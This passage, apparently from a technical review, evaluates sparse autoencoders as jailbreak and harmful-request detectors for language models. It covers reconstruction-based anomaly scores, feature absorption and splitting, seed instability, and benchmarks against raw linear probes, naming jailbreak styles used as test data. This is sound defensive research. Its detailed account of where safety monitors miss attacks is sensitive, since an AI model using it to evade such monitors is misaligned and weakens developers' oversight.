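The replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from many different models, and Kissane and colleagues suggested that replies from the model under study might work better. Google DeepMind has since done this for its Gemma 3 models (270 million to 27 billion parameters) in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The team first trained SAEs on text like Gemma's pretraining data, then fine-tuned a copy of each one for the chat version of the model, using prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and another public dataset, with replies that Gemma itself wrote.

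This gives developers a chat SAE without training one from scratch, but it doesn't show how well the SAE works on chats. McDougall and colleagues ran their evaluations on pretraining text unless they noted otherwise, and they measured reconstruction on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Pretraining text rarely contains the markers on which Kissane's refusal features were active. McDougall and colleagues list detecting jailbreaks among the open problems that their SAEs might help with.

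Other researchers have added harmful material to the training data on purpose. The model card *Safety Dictionary Top-K* describes SAEs for three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the SAEs' training data is general web text, and the other half is prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, with replies from the model that each SAE reads. The card gives no test scores.

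A mix like this should help an SAE form features for harmful requests, which detectors based on a probe or a named feature need. It may make an anomaly score less useful, because training on harmful prompts makes the SAE better at reconstructing them, so they look less unusual. These are TopK SAEs with k = 64, so only the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. A developer should therefore choose the kind of detector before the SAE.

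### Which text counts as normal

The energy score takes its error scale s and firing rates pᵢ from the SAE's training set, so a high score means an input is unusual for that set. In the GPT-2 experiment by Suresh and colleagues, the SAE's training set was also the model's own. In their Llama experiment, it was LMSYS-Chat-1M, which is far narrower than the text Meta trained Llama on.

Kissane and colleagues measured L0 and reconstruction for each SAE on both kinds of text, but they did not compute anomaly scores. Variance explained is 100% if the SAE reconstructs activations perfectly and 0% if it always predicts the mean activation.

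| Test text | SAE training text | L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 81.2% |
| Chats | Web text | 75 | 75.4% |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.8% |
| Web text | Chats | 71 | 74.2% |

On chats, the web SAE uses 32% more features than the chat SAE and leaves 30% more variance unexplained. On web text, the chat SAE uses 13% more features than the web SAE and leaves 35% more variance unexplained. The model is the same throughout, so these gaps must come from the SAEs. Both signals in the energy score mark ordinary chats as unusual when computed with the web SAE, even though Qwen's developers built the model for chatting.

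The firing rates can make this worse. Suppose a feature for one of the chat markers is active on 1 in 10,000 tokens of web text but on 1 in 20 tokens of chat. Its weight in the energy score is 9.2 with the web rate and 2.9 with the chat rate. At a strength of 2, using the web rate adds 18.4 to the score at every such marker instead of 5.9, even when the prompt is harmless.

Suresh and colleagues say that using the SAE as a stand-in for the model assumes high explained variance. But explained variance depends on the test text, as the table shows, so a high value on the SAE's training data doesn't guarantee a high value on other text.

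Chat logs may be the better reference anyway. Llama's pretraining data contains so many kinds of text that few prompts would look unusual next to it, and safety teams want to know whether a prompt differs from normal use. This argument reasonably supports using the score as an alarm, but not as a measure of the model's limits. It also implies that developers should use their own traffic as the reference, since prompts to a bank's support assistant, for example, look very different from those in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

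Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tried the opposite, making the reference text as close to the model as possible. They had each model generate text from only a start marker, then trained an SAE on that text. They argue that text outside the model's own distribution makes an SAE learn "fake features" that misrepresent the model.

If that is right, SAEs trained on a model's own text should also agree more with each other. Cho and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs from different random starts and counted the features in one that had a close match in the other:

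| Model | Model's own text | Comparison texts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 71.5% | 61.1% to 71.4% (instruction datasets) |
| Pythia 2.8B | 29.1% | 12.8% to 22.3% (instruction datasets) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 9.4% and 10.7% (web text) |

The Pythia models had no instruction training, so instruction datasets differ from the text they were trained on. For the larger Pythia, the model's own text works clearly better than the instruction datasets, but for the smaller one it only matches the best of them. On Llama, the model's own text has no advantage over web text. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models have learned, while the text they generate is not.

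Their other results are more favorable. Probes on the SAEs trained on generated text did best in 12 of 18 comparisons with web-text SAEs, though the tasks were things like grammar and sentiment, not safety. In five of seven models, these SAEs also had a lower share of fake features, which they define as features active on more than 10% of random token sequences. That measure is ambiguous for anomaly detection because it counts both features that are active on everything, which are useless, and features that are active on random tokens but almost never on normal text, which would be useful.

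Cho and colleagues didn't test any chat models or anomaly detectors, so it's still unknown whether an SAE trained on a model's own text gives a better anomaly score. A fair test would compute the score with two SAEs for the same chat model, one trained on the model's own replies and one on web text, and check whether they rank the same prompts as unusual.

### Anomalies that have no feature

An SAE cannot learn a feature for something that never occurs in its training text, such as a new kind of attack. This is a serious objection to using an SAE as an anomaly detector, because the most worrying anomalies are those nobody has collected yet.

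*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses an SAE trained on general text to compare a model's refusals with its wrong answers. The refusal direction splits into several features for tone, such as polite or official language, but no feature marks confabulation, where the model makes up an answer. The SAE's training text may explain the missing feature, but the model may also have no separate direction for confabulation. The list of features alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

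The usual reply is that a missing feature should still increase the reconstruction error, because whatever the SAE can't express ends up in the residual x − x̂. In the toy example above, the third component of the harmful request had no active feature, and the error was 0.45 instead of 0.29. A detector could pick up this difference if the errors on ordinary prompts vary by less.

This reply works for reconstruction error, but much less well for the energy score. The feature term dominated that score on GPT-2, so a missing feature could double the reconstruction error and barely change the total. A developer relying on reconstruction error to catch new attacks should set a separate threshold for it.

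It's also unclear why the autoencoder should be sparse if only its error matters. An ordinary autoencoder with a narrow middle layer also has a reconstruction error, and it is simpler to train. It loses whatever lies outside the few dimensions it keeps, whereas an SAE loses whatever it can't express with a few of its features. Which loss better reveals an attack depends on the attack, so the two have to be compared experimentally.

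There are two ways to make more use of the features. One is to look for unusual combinations of common features. For example, features for chemistry and fiction may each be common in normal prompts but rarely occur together. The other is to include unscreened traffic in the SAE's training data, so that features for unknown attacks can form, and then use a smaller set of trusted prompts to learn which features are normal. A feature that is active in the traffic but never in the trusted prompts would then be worth investigating. This only works if an attack is common enough in the traffic for the SAE to learn a feature for it, and the Pile result suggests that SAEs often don't learn features for rare patterns.

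### Prompts longer than the training text

A prompt can fall outside an SAE's training distribution just because it is long. One public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small was trained on 128-token pieces of web text. On 1,024-token passages from the same corpus, their L0 and reconstruction error are normal for roughly the first 128 tokens and then rise steeply. Substituting the reconstructions for the model's activations also makes its predictions much worse at these later positions.

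The text here is ordinary, and GPT-2 handles passages of this length without trouble. The activations don't get larger at later positions, so their size can't explain the rise. An anomaly score would still go up, because both of its signals do.

The failure is much worse in the early layers. SAEs in the last layers still work fairly well up to about 200 tokens. Part of the reason may be that GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the residual stream, and an SAE trained on 128 positions has no features for the others. That could explain most of the error at the start of the model, but position vectors make up only a small part of the activations in later layers.

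Many newer models, including Llama, encode position inside the attention calculation instead of adding a position vector. Their SAEs may work better on long prompts, but a developer can't assume this. Training lengths also vary. Cho and colleagues used between 128 and 1,024 tokens, and the Safety Dictionary SAEs were trained on sequences of 4,096. A chatbot conversation with an attached document can easily be longer than any of these.

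Jailbreaks are often longer than plain requests because they wrap the request in a story or a set of rules. If an anomaly score separates jailbreaks from short harmless questions, the score may reflect only length. Comparing jailbreaks with harmless prompts of the same length would control for length.

### Comparing the SAE's data with live traffic

Before setting any threshold, a developer should run the SAE on two samples, one from its own training text and one from the harmless traffic that the detector will meet. Three measurements are worth comparing:

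- Reconstruction error, divided by the variance of the activations in a single reference sample. Using each sample's own variance would hide part of the difference.
- L0 per token, unless the SAE is a TopK model.
- The number of features that are active in the traffic but never in the training sample.

The last of these needs a baseline, since even two samples of the same text won't activate exactly the same rare features. In a million tokens, a feature that activates on average once in 333,000 tokens has about a 5% chance of never activating. Splitting the training sample in half and counting the features that activate in only one half shows how many new features to expect by chance. The traffic sample should be the same size as one of those halves.

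The developer should split the results by language, position in the conversation and chat template, because an overall average can hide a problem that affects one group of users. For the template, it helps to run the same prompts with and without the markers, and with the product's actual system prompt. If the score jumps when the markers are present, the SAE probably wasn't trained on them.

Language affects what features mean as well as how many there are. *Low resourced languages get jailbroken more* reports a feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B that predicts refusal in English but compliance in Japanese. This is one feature, and the English evidence is modest (p = 0.014) given that an SAE has thousands of features to choose from. But a detector that monitors a specific feature could fail in this way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found a similar problem within a single concept.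 Gemma 2 features that indicate whether a question can be answered transferred inconsistently between datasets.

If the traffic differs from the SAE's training data mainly in how often familiar features are active, recalculating s and pᵢ on harmless traffic may be enough. Recalculating them won't help if the SAE lacks features it needs, and a large rise in reconstruction error on one language or on long conversations suggests that features are missing. In that case the developer can fine-tune the SAE on the traffic, much as McDougall and colleagues did with chats. But some of that traffic may contain attacks, and an SAE that has learned to reconstruct them will be less likely to flag them as anomalies.

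## Small and large dictionaries for the same model

A developer also has to decide how many features the SAE should have. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They found that a larger SAE adds new features but also splits some of the smaller SAE's features and merges others. An alarm tied to one named feature can therefore stop working when the dictionary size changes, and a score that sums over all features needs at least a new threshold.

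### Stitching two SAEs together

Leask and colleagues wanted to know whether the extra features in a larger SAE contain new information or only describe the same information more finely. Their method, stitching, moves features from the larger SAE into the smaller one:

1. For each feature in the larger SAE, find the feature in the smaller SAE with the most similar direction. Cosine similarity measures this, and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
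2. Call the feature "novel" if the similarity is below 0.7, and a "reconstruction" feature otherwise. (For Gemma the cut-off was 0.4.)
3. Add the novel features to the smaller SAE. On average, its reconstruction error falls and its L0 rises.
4. Swap the remaining features in groups, taking out the old features that resemble the new ones. This almost always lowers L0.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, which had 768 features. Adding those 657 to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, about half of the difference in error between the two. The smallest SAE's error therefore came partly from missing information, not only from describing things too coarsely.

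One of the novel features responds to the phrase "make sure". Where this feature is active, the smaller SAE's error is 22% higher than elsewhere, compared with 13% for the larger SAE. An anomaly detector built on the smaller SAE would therefore treat a common English phrase as slightly unusual.

Leask and colleagues trained all the GPT-2 SAEs with the same sparsity penalty:

| Features | L0 | Reconstruction error |
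|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The error keeps falling as the dictionary grows, while L0 hardly changes beyond 6,144 features. But a larger dictionary isn't always more faithful. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on SAEs trained for Qwen3 1.7B with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. On the outputs of the attention layers, the larger SAEs preserved the model's predictions less consistently at the same L0. The paper suggests that this is because features split too finely, but it doesn't measure splitting.

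### Taking large features apart

Larger dictionaries may do more than split broad features into narrow ones, as when "math" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". Leask and colleagues found that some features in the larger SAEs resembled several features in the smaller one, which suggests that features also merge.

The size of an SAE can change which features it learns, as an example with colored shapes shows. A small SAE might have three color features and three shape features, and use one of each to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination of color and shape, and represent the blue square with only one. Training rewards using fewer features at once, so it favors the nine combined features even if color and shape are independent.

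To test this on real features, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the feature directions of another SAE. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 features and was trained to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 SAE from about four of those features. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, space and words starting with E, among others. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

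The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. But its features closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which supports the idea that large SAEs combine features that small ones represent separately.

For a safety monitor, merging features is as troublesome as splitting them. Suppose a developer flags prompts that activate both "explosives" and "step-by-step instructions". A larger SAE might have a single feature for instructions about explosives and leave both original features at zero on exactly those prompts. No dictionary size avoids this in general. In tests by Leask and colleagues, the accuracy of single-feature classifiers depended on both the dictionary size and the dataset, and no size was consistently best.

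### A general feature that misses specific cases

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a related failure that is harder to notice, in which a specific feature absorbs a general one. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B has a feature that is active on most words starting with S. It is inactive on the word "short", although Gemma can spell "short" and a linear probe on the raw activation detects the S. A second feature, for the word "short" itself, is active instead. Its direction contains a small "starts with S" component, and when they removed this component, switching the feature off no longer had much effect on Gemma's spelling.

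Absorption reduces the training penalty. Suppose a model represents "pathogen" and "anthrax" as perpendicular directions a and b of length 1, and every anthrax prompt has the activation a + b. Two separate features need a strength of 1 each, which gives an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along a + b reconstructs the activation equally well with a strength of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The SAE can save 0.59λ on every such prompt by keeping the "pathogen" feature at zero:

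| | Other pathogen prompt (a) | Anthrax prompt (a + b) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of "pathogen" feature | 1 | 0 |
| Strength of "anthrax" feature | 0 | 1.41 |
| Activation measured along a | 1 | 1 |

An alarm that goes off when the "pathogen" feature exceeds 0.5 would catch the first prompt and miss the second. The developer would have little reason to suspect this, because people usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Those texts would all be about pathogens and would not include the anthrax prompts.

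Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with four artificial features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, absorption appeared. The general feature still had the right direction in the decoder, but the encoder kept it at zero whenever the specific feature was present.

This suggests repairing the diagnostic by measuring the activation along the feature's direction, as in the last row of the table, instead of the feature's strength. The result is a raw linear probe whose direction comes from an SAE. It may cause more false alarms, since other features can also have a component along a, so a developer would have to test it like any other probe.

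An SAE probe can also avoid the problem by giving weight to the "anthrax" feature, but only if its labeled examples include anthrax. Otherwise it may rely on "pathogen" and miss the same cases.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They studied first-letter features and didn't measure how often absorption affects features for dangerous topics. But the same incentive exists wherever a specific concept implies a general one, as in most categories of harm. The practical test is to list specific cases, including rare ones, and check the alarm on each one separately.

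### ConceptGuard and its broad features

A small dictionary leaves less room for splitting and absorption, but its features may be too broad. Aswal and Hudelot (2025) trained an SAE for *LLMSymGuard*, a guardrail also called ConceptGuard, using first-attention-layer activations from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on 1,500 harmful prompts. Its expansion factor was 4, so it had four times as many features as the activation has entries, or 8,192.

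Only 473 features had more than negligible average activity. Aswal and Hudelot set aside 339 of these because they responded mainly to punctuation, common words or boilerplate, which left 134 meaningful ones. All 134 were active on several categories of harm, and 131 were active on "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". The activity of any one of these features is therefore very weak evidence of what kind of harm a prompt involves.

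It isn't clear that the dictionary size is to blame. Aswal and Hudelot blame the training data, in which this category accounts for many of the labels, and they didn't try another size. Their method of assigning categories also inflates the count. They looked up the prompts behind each feature's ten strongest activations and gave the feature every category that appeared among them. If a third of the training prompts were in one category, ten prompts picked at random would include it 98% of the time, about the same rate as 131 out of 134. The figure could therefore arise even if the features were unrelated to the category.

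Aswal and Hudelot's guardrail combines the 134 features with simple rules, which they tested on 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Blocking a prompt whenever any of the features was unusually strong caught 92.8% of the harmful prompts but also blocked 91.2% of the harmless ones. The best rule required eight unusually strong features on the same token, and it caught 78.8% of the harmful prompts and blocked 21.6% of the harmless ones. These figures may be optimistic, because Aswal and Hudelot searched for the best settings and don't mention using separate prompts for the search.

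### Features that depend on the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much the random seed matters by training pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They paired each feature with one in the other SAE to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

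By this measure, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features each, and only 30% on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. Adding seeds helped slowly, and with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them were still missing from the other eight. Some of these missing features had a clear meaning, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a clear label doesn't mean another training run would produce the same feature.

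Leask and colleagues got a very different result for GPT-2, where 94% of features had a close match in another SAE of the same size. Their SAEs were mostly smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty, while the main results of Paulo and Belrose are for TopK. Both differences matter, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of features matched across five seeds in SAEs with just 15 features, though so few features can't describe many different dangers.

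The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns, and reconstruction error can hide this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but just 2% of the features closely matched the reference. With 50 million, 29% did. More data also didn't reliably reduce absorption. Good reconstruction by an SAE trained on a small sample of traffic therefore doesn't show that its individual features would be the same with more data.

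### How splitting shifts the energy score

Splitting also changes the energy score of Suresh and colleagues, because its weights depend on how often features are active. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of inputs and has a strength of 2 on a certain prompt. It contributes

2 × log(0.9 / 0.1) = 4.39

In a larger SAE, this feature splits into two that are never active together, each on 5% of inputs. One of them is active on the same prompt with the same strength, and it contributes

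2 × log(0.95 / 0.05) = 5.89

The score has risen by 1.50, although the prompt and the language model are the same. If 40 features on a prompt split like this, the total rises from 176 to 236, and a threshold of 200 would flag a prompt that used to pass.

The GPT-2 SAEs show how large the effect could be. As the dictionary grows from 6,144 to 98,304 features, L0 stays at about 44, so the share of tokens on which the average feature is active falls from 0.71% to 0.045%. The weight of a feature with the average firing rate rises from 4.9 to 7.7.

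A developer who changes the dictionary must therefore recalculate s and pᵢ and refit the threshold on harmless prompts. These steps correct a shift that affects all prompts equally, but some features split more than others. Suppose a second prompt activates a feature with a firing rate of 8% at a strength of 2, which contributes 4.88. The second prompt looks more unusual than the first before the split, but less unusual afterward, because the split raises the first prompt's value from 4.39 to 5.89. No threshold can restore the original order, so the developer has to repeat the whole evaluation.

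### What the SAE type does to L0 and stability

Because a TopK SAE gives every token the same L0, only two signals remain besides reconstruction error. One is the weighted sum in the energy score, which can still change because an odd token may activate rarer features. The other is the number of distinct features activated over a whole prompt. With k = 64, a 100-token prompt can activate from 64 features, if every token uses the same ones, to 6,400. Suresh and colleagues counted distinct features per story in their typo experiment, and a similar count could be made with TopK.

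With BatchTopK and JumpReLU, L0 can still vary between tokens. For BatchTopK, a developer should check that the software switches to a fixed threshold after training, set to the average of the smallest values kept in each training batch. If it still picks the largest values in each batch, a prompt's L0 depends on which other prompts are processed with it. Suresh and colleagues tested neither type, so their results don't show how well the energy score works with them.

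The type also affects how reproducible the features are. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2 with different seeds, and compared them with other types at the same dictionary size of 16,384. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%:

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features | Does L0 vary between tokens? |
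|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% | Yes |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% | Yes |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% | Yes, after training |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% | No |

The ReLU SAE has by far the most stable features but the worst reconstruction. It is a reasonable choice for an anomaly score that uses L0. The better reconstruction of the other types may matter more for a detector based on reconstruction error alone. Longer training doesn't remove the unstable features. About 8% of the TopK SAE's features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

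### Whether scores are steadier than features

Suresh and colleagues defend relying on an overall score by arguing that the subspace the features span (all the directions that can be built from them) is consistent across seeds.

This argument is weak if taken literally. The GPT-2 activations have 512 entries and the SAE has thousands of features, which probably span the whole space regardless of the seed. The score also depends on more than the span. Suppose one SAE has the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both pairs span the same plane, but representing the activation (1, 0) takes one feature in the first SAE and two in the second, so its L0 doubles.

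Gerasimov and colleagues provide better evidence. They looked only at the unstable features and found that these occupy a smaller part of the space than the stable ones, and that this part is much the same for every seed. This suggests that SAEs often find the same region and divide it differently. Removing unstable features also damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. They caution that different divisions of the same region may not explain every unstable feature.

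Features that matter little for reconstruction can still matter for an anomaly score. On average, the unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens and the stable ones on 0.44%. At those rates, the energy score gives the unstable features a weight of 6.3 and the stable ones 5.4, so an unstable feature counts for more at the same activation strength. Unstable features also respond more often to word fragments, capitalization and punctuation. Typos and disguised jailbreaks change these, so part of the score on such prompts may come from features that would not reappear if the dictionary were trained with another seed.

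The direct evidence on the score comes from the seed check on the small GPT-2, where the distributions of scores were nearly identical. That check used L1-trained SAEs, the most stable type in the table above, at a single dictionary size. Matching distributions also don't guarantee that each prompt keeps its score. If two SAEs each flag 100 of the same 5,000 harmless prompts, they have the same false positive rate even if they flag entirely different prompts. Gerasimov and colleagues tested reconstruction, next-token predictions and the geometry of the features, but not safety detectors. A score over all features is plausibly steadier than any single feature, but this still needs testing for jailbreaks.

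### Repeating the evaluation

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting how stable features are across seeds alongside the reconstruction loss. For a safety detector, the developer should also repeat the detection test with at least two dictionary sizes, two sparsity levels and two seeds, which requires at least eight SAEs to cover every combination.

For each SAE, the developer should refit s, pᵢ and the threshold on the same harmless prompts, and compare the share of attacks caught at the same false positive rate. The overlap between the lists of flagged prompts is also worth recording. If the results vary between SAEs by more than the detector's lead over a raw probe, that lead may be due to a lucky choice of SAE. The developer can pick the best of the eight SAEs, as long as its final score comes from prompts not used to choose it.

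If an alarm relies on a named feature, the developer should look for the closest feature in each of the other SAEs and test all of these features on the list of specific cases. A feature without a close match in the other SAEs is a poor basis for an alarm. Gerasimov and colleagues also show a way to get more reproducible features. They pooled the features from several SAEs, built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often and trained it briefly. Its reconstruction quality was nearly the same as that of a standard SAE.

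Ready-made SAEs cover only part of this check. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection for Gemma 2 offers several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, but the DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that all of its SAEs started from the same random seed. Testing other seeds therefore requires training new SAEs. Results from Ghosh and colleagues suggest that 25 to 50 million training tokens may be enough for a detector that uses reconstruction error, while an alarm on a named feature needs far more.

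## Sparse features against plain linear probes for harmful intent

An SAE detector is worth the extra work only if it does something that a linear probe on the raw activations can't. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of the two in March 2025. They trained probes on SAE features and on raw activations to recognize harmful requests, then tested them on new jailbreaks. The raw-activation probe made almost no mistakes. The SAE probes did worse, even after the team fine-tuned the SAEs on chats. Partly because of this result, the team deprioritized fundamental research on SAEs.

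### The harmful-intent test

In this test, a prompt counts as harmful if the user asks for something harmful, even if a jailbreak gets the model to comply. A detector therefore can't succeed just by recognizing refusals.

The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with ordinary instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. The 3,850 OOD prompts came from other sources: harmful requests from AdvBench, harmless prompts that models often refuse, and an internal set of chats. Smith and colleagues also disguised some prompts, using different disguises for training and testing:

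| | Training | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks added to harmful requests | Three role plays and an optimized suffix | "Evil Confidant" and "Pliny" prompts |
| Harmless tasks built around harmful text | Count the words, or ignore one item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals, or list synonyms |

The harmless tasks make the test harder, because a request to count the words in a bomb recipe contains all the keywords of a harmful request.

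The probes used activations from layer 20. Taking each feature's maximum over the whole prompt worked best, but using only its value at the marker that ends the user's turn worked nearly as well, so information about harm seems to collect there.

### What the SAE probes missed

The raw probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the OOD prompts. Most single SAE features couldn't fit the training set. An SAE probe with about 20 features fit the training set well and handled new prompts of the same kinds, but it did clearly worse on the OOD set.

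Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought a probe with only a few meaningful features would not rely on accidental differences between the datasets, while a raw probe could.

The SAEs may have trailed the raw probe because they lacked chat features, as Kissane and colleagues had found for refusal. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats closed about half the gap, and the best single feature then came close to the raw probe in some cases. Training new SAEs entirely on chats worked no better than fine-tuning. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data didn't clearly help either, so training an SAE on harmful prompts won't necessarily make it a better detector.

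The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂. These probes aren't limited to a few features, so any loss should come mainly from what the SAE failed to rebuild. The table gives the drop in performance compared with the raw probe, presumably in AUROC:

| SAE | Training | Test, same kinds of prompts | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

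On familiar kinds of prompts, the autoencoder's reconstruction preserves nearly all the information the probe uses. It loses information on unfamiliar kinds, and fine-tuning recovers only about a fifth of that loss. Fine-tuning may therefore help much more by concentrating the concept of harmful intent in fewer features than by preserving more of the signal.

A drop of 0.048 in AUROC can mean that a detector misses many more harmful prompts. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.999 catches about 98% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, while one with an AUROC of 0.951 catches only about half.

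This result covers one concept in one model, and the raw probe scored 0.999, so an SAE probe could at best match it. A harder test could have shown a difference in either direction. The SAE also helped the team clean the training data. One of the best features for separating the two training datasets responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed differences like this before the final comparison, and the raw probe might have generalized less well without that cleaning.

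### The same comparison on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had been on a newspaper's front page. Most of their experiments also used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, but with activations from the last token only.

The researchers simulated a developer who must choose a probe before seeing test results, so that a lucky choice among many SAE probes would not be rewarded. For each task, they picked the best of five raw-activation methods on validation data and recorded its test score. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the process. An SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly.

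They then looked for conditions in which an SAE should help:

- With scarce data, they used as few as two training examples.
- With imbalanced data, as few as 5% of the examples were positive.
- With noisy labels, they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- With shifted data, they tested on translated or otherwise altered prompts.

SAE probes gave no average improvement in the first three conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression on the shifted data. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because the feature wasn't active on the French phrase.

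Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had found a slight advantage for their biological-weapons SAE probes when using each feature's maximum over the prompt. For the raw baseline, they took the maximum of each activation entry, which carries little meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger raw baseline that learns which tokens matter:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ), with aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ)

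Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The probe learns a vector q, which sets how much weight each token gets, and a vector v, which measures the concept at that token. Using maximums raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. Adding the new baseline cut that share to 8.7%.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues report in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that SAE features beat both raw activations and word counts on safety tasks, with a macro F1 above 0.8. (F1 combines the share of positives caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and macro F1 averages it over the classes.) Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the SAE probes could use every token, while the probes on raw activations could use only one. That could explain the advantage, though only a rerun with stronger raw-activation probes would settle it.

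### How good reconstruction can lose the harm signal

One explanation for these results is that the SAE drops information about harm because it accounts for too little variance, just as the toy SAE dropped small components. Suppose each activation has two entries. The first depends on the topic and is either 3 or 7. The second is 0.2 for harmful prompts and −0.2 for harmless ones. If all four combinations are equally common, the first entry has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 0.04, about 1% of the total.

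Now suppose the SAE has only one feature, and ignore the L1 penalty. Pointing the feature along the topic direction gives the lowest error:

| Prompt | x | z | x̂ | x − x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, topic A | (3, −0.2) | 3 | (3, 0) | (0, −0.2) |
| Harmful, topic A | (3, 0.2) | 3 | (3, 0) | (0, 0.2) |
| Harmless, topic B | (7, −0.2) | 7 | (7, 0) | (0, −0.2) |
| Harmful, topic B | (7, 0.2) | 7 | (7, 0) | (0, 0.2) |

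The SAE explains 99% of the variance, but no probe on its latent vector z can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them either, because it is 0.04 for every prompt. A linear probe on the raw activations separates them perfectly, using the sign of the second entry.

Real SAEs have thousands of features, but an L1 penalty can still make them leave out a small component. With penalty weight λ, representing a separate component of size c with strength s adds (c − s)² + λs to the loss. If c is at most λ/2, this sum is smallest at s = 0, so the optimal SAE leaves the component out.

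A larger SAE might instead learn features that each combine harm with one topic, as in the colored shapes example, and a probe that uses only a few of these features would miss harm in new topics. Smith and colleagues think several causes of this kind are plausible, including missing directions and features that don't capture the concept cleanly. They also suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might not help a sparse probe.

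The reconstruction probes partly support the idea that the SAE lost some of the signal. They still worked on familiar prompts, which they would not have done if the SAE had dropped the whole harm direction. The SAE probably kept enough information to recognize the training attacks but lost some that matters for new ones.

### A benchmark with larger gaps

In 2026, Rahman, in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, introduced SAEGuardBench, which compares eight detection methods on six datasets. Raw probes had the higher AUROC on all four models:

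| Model | Raw probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

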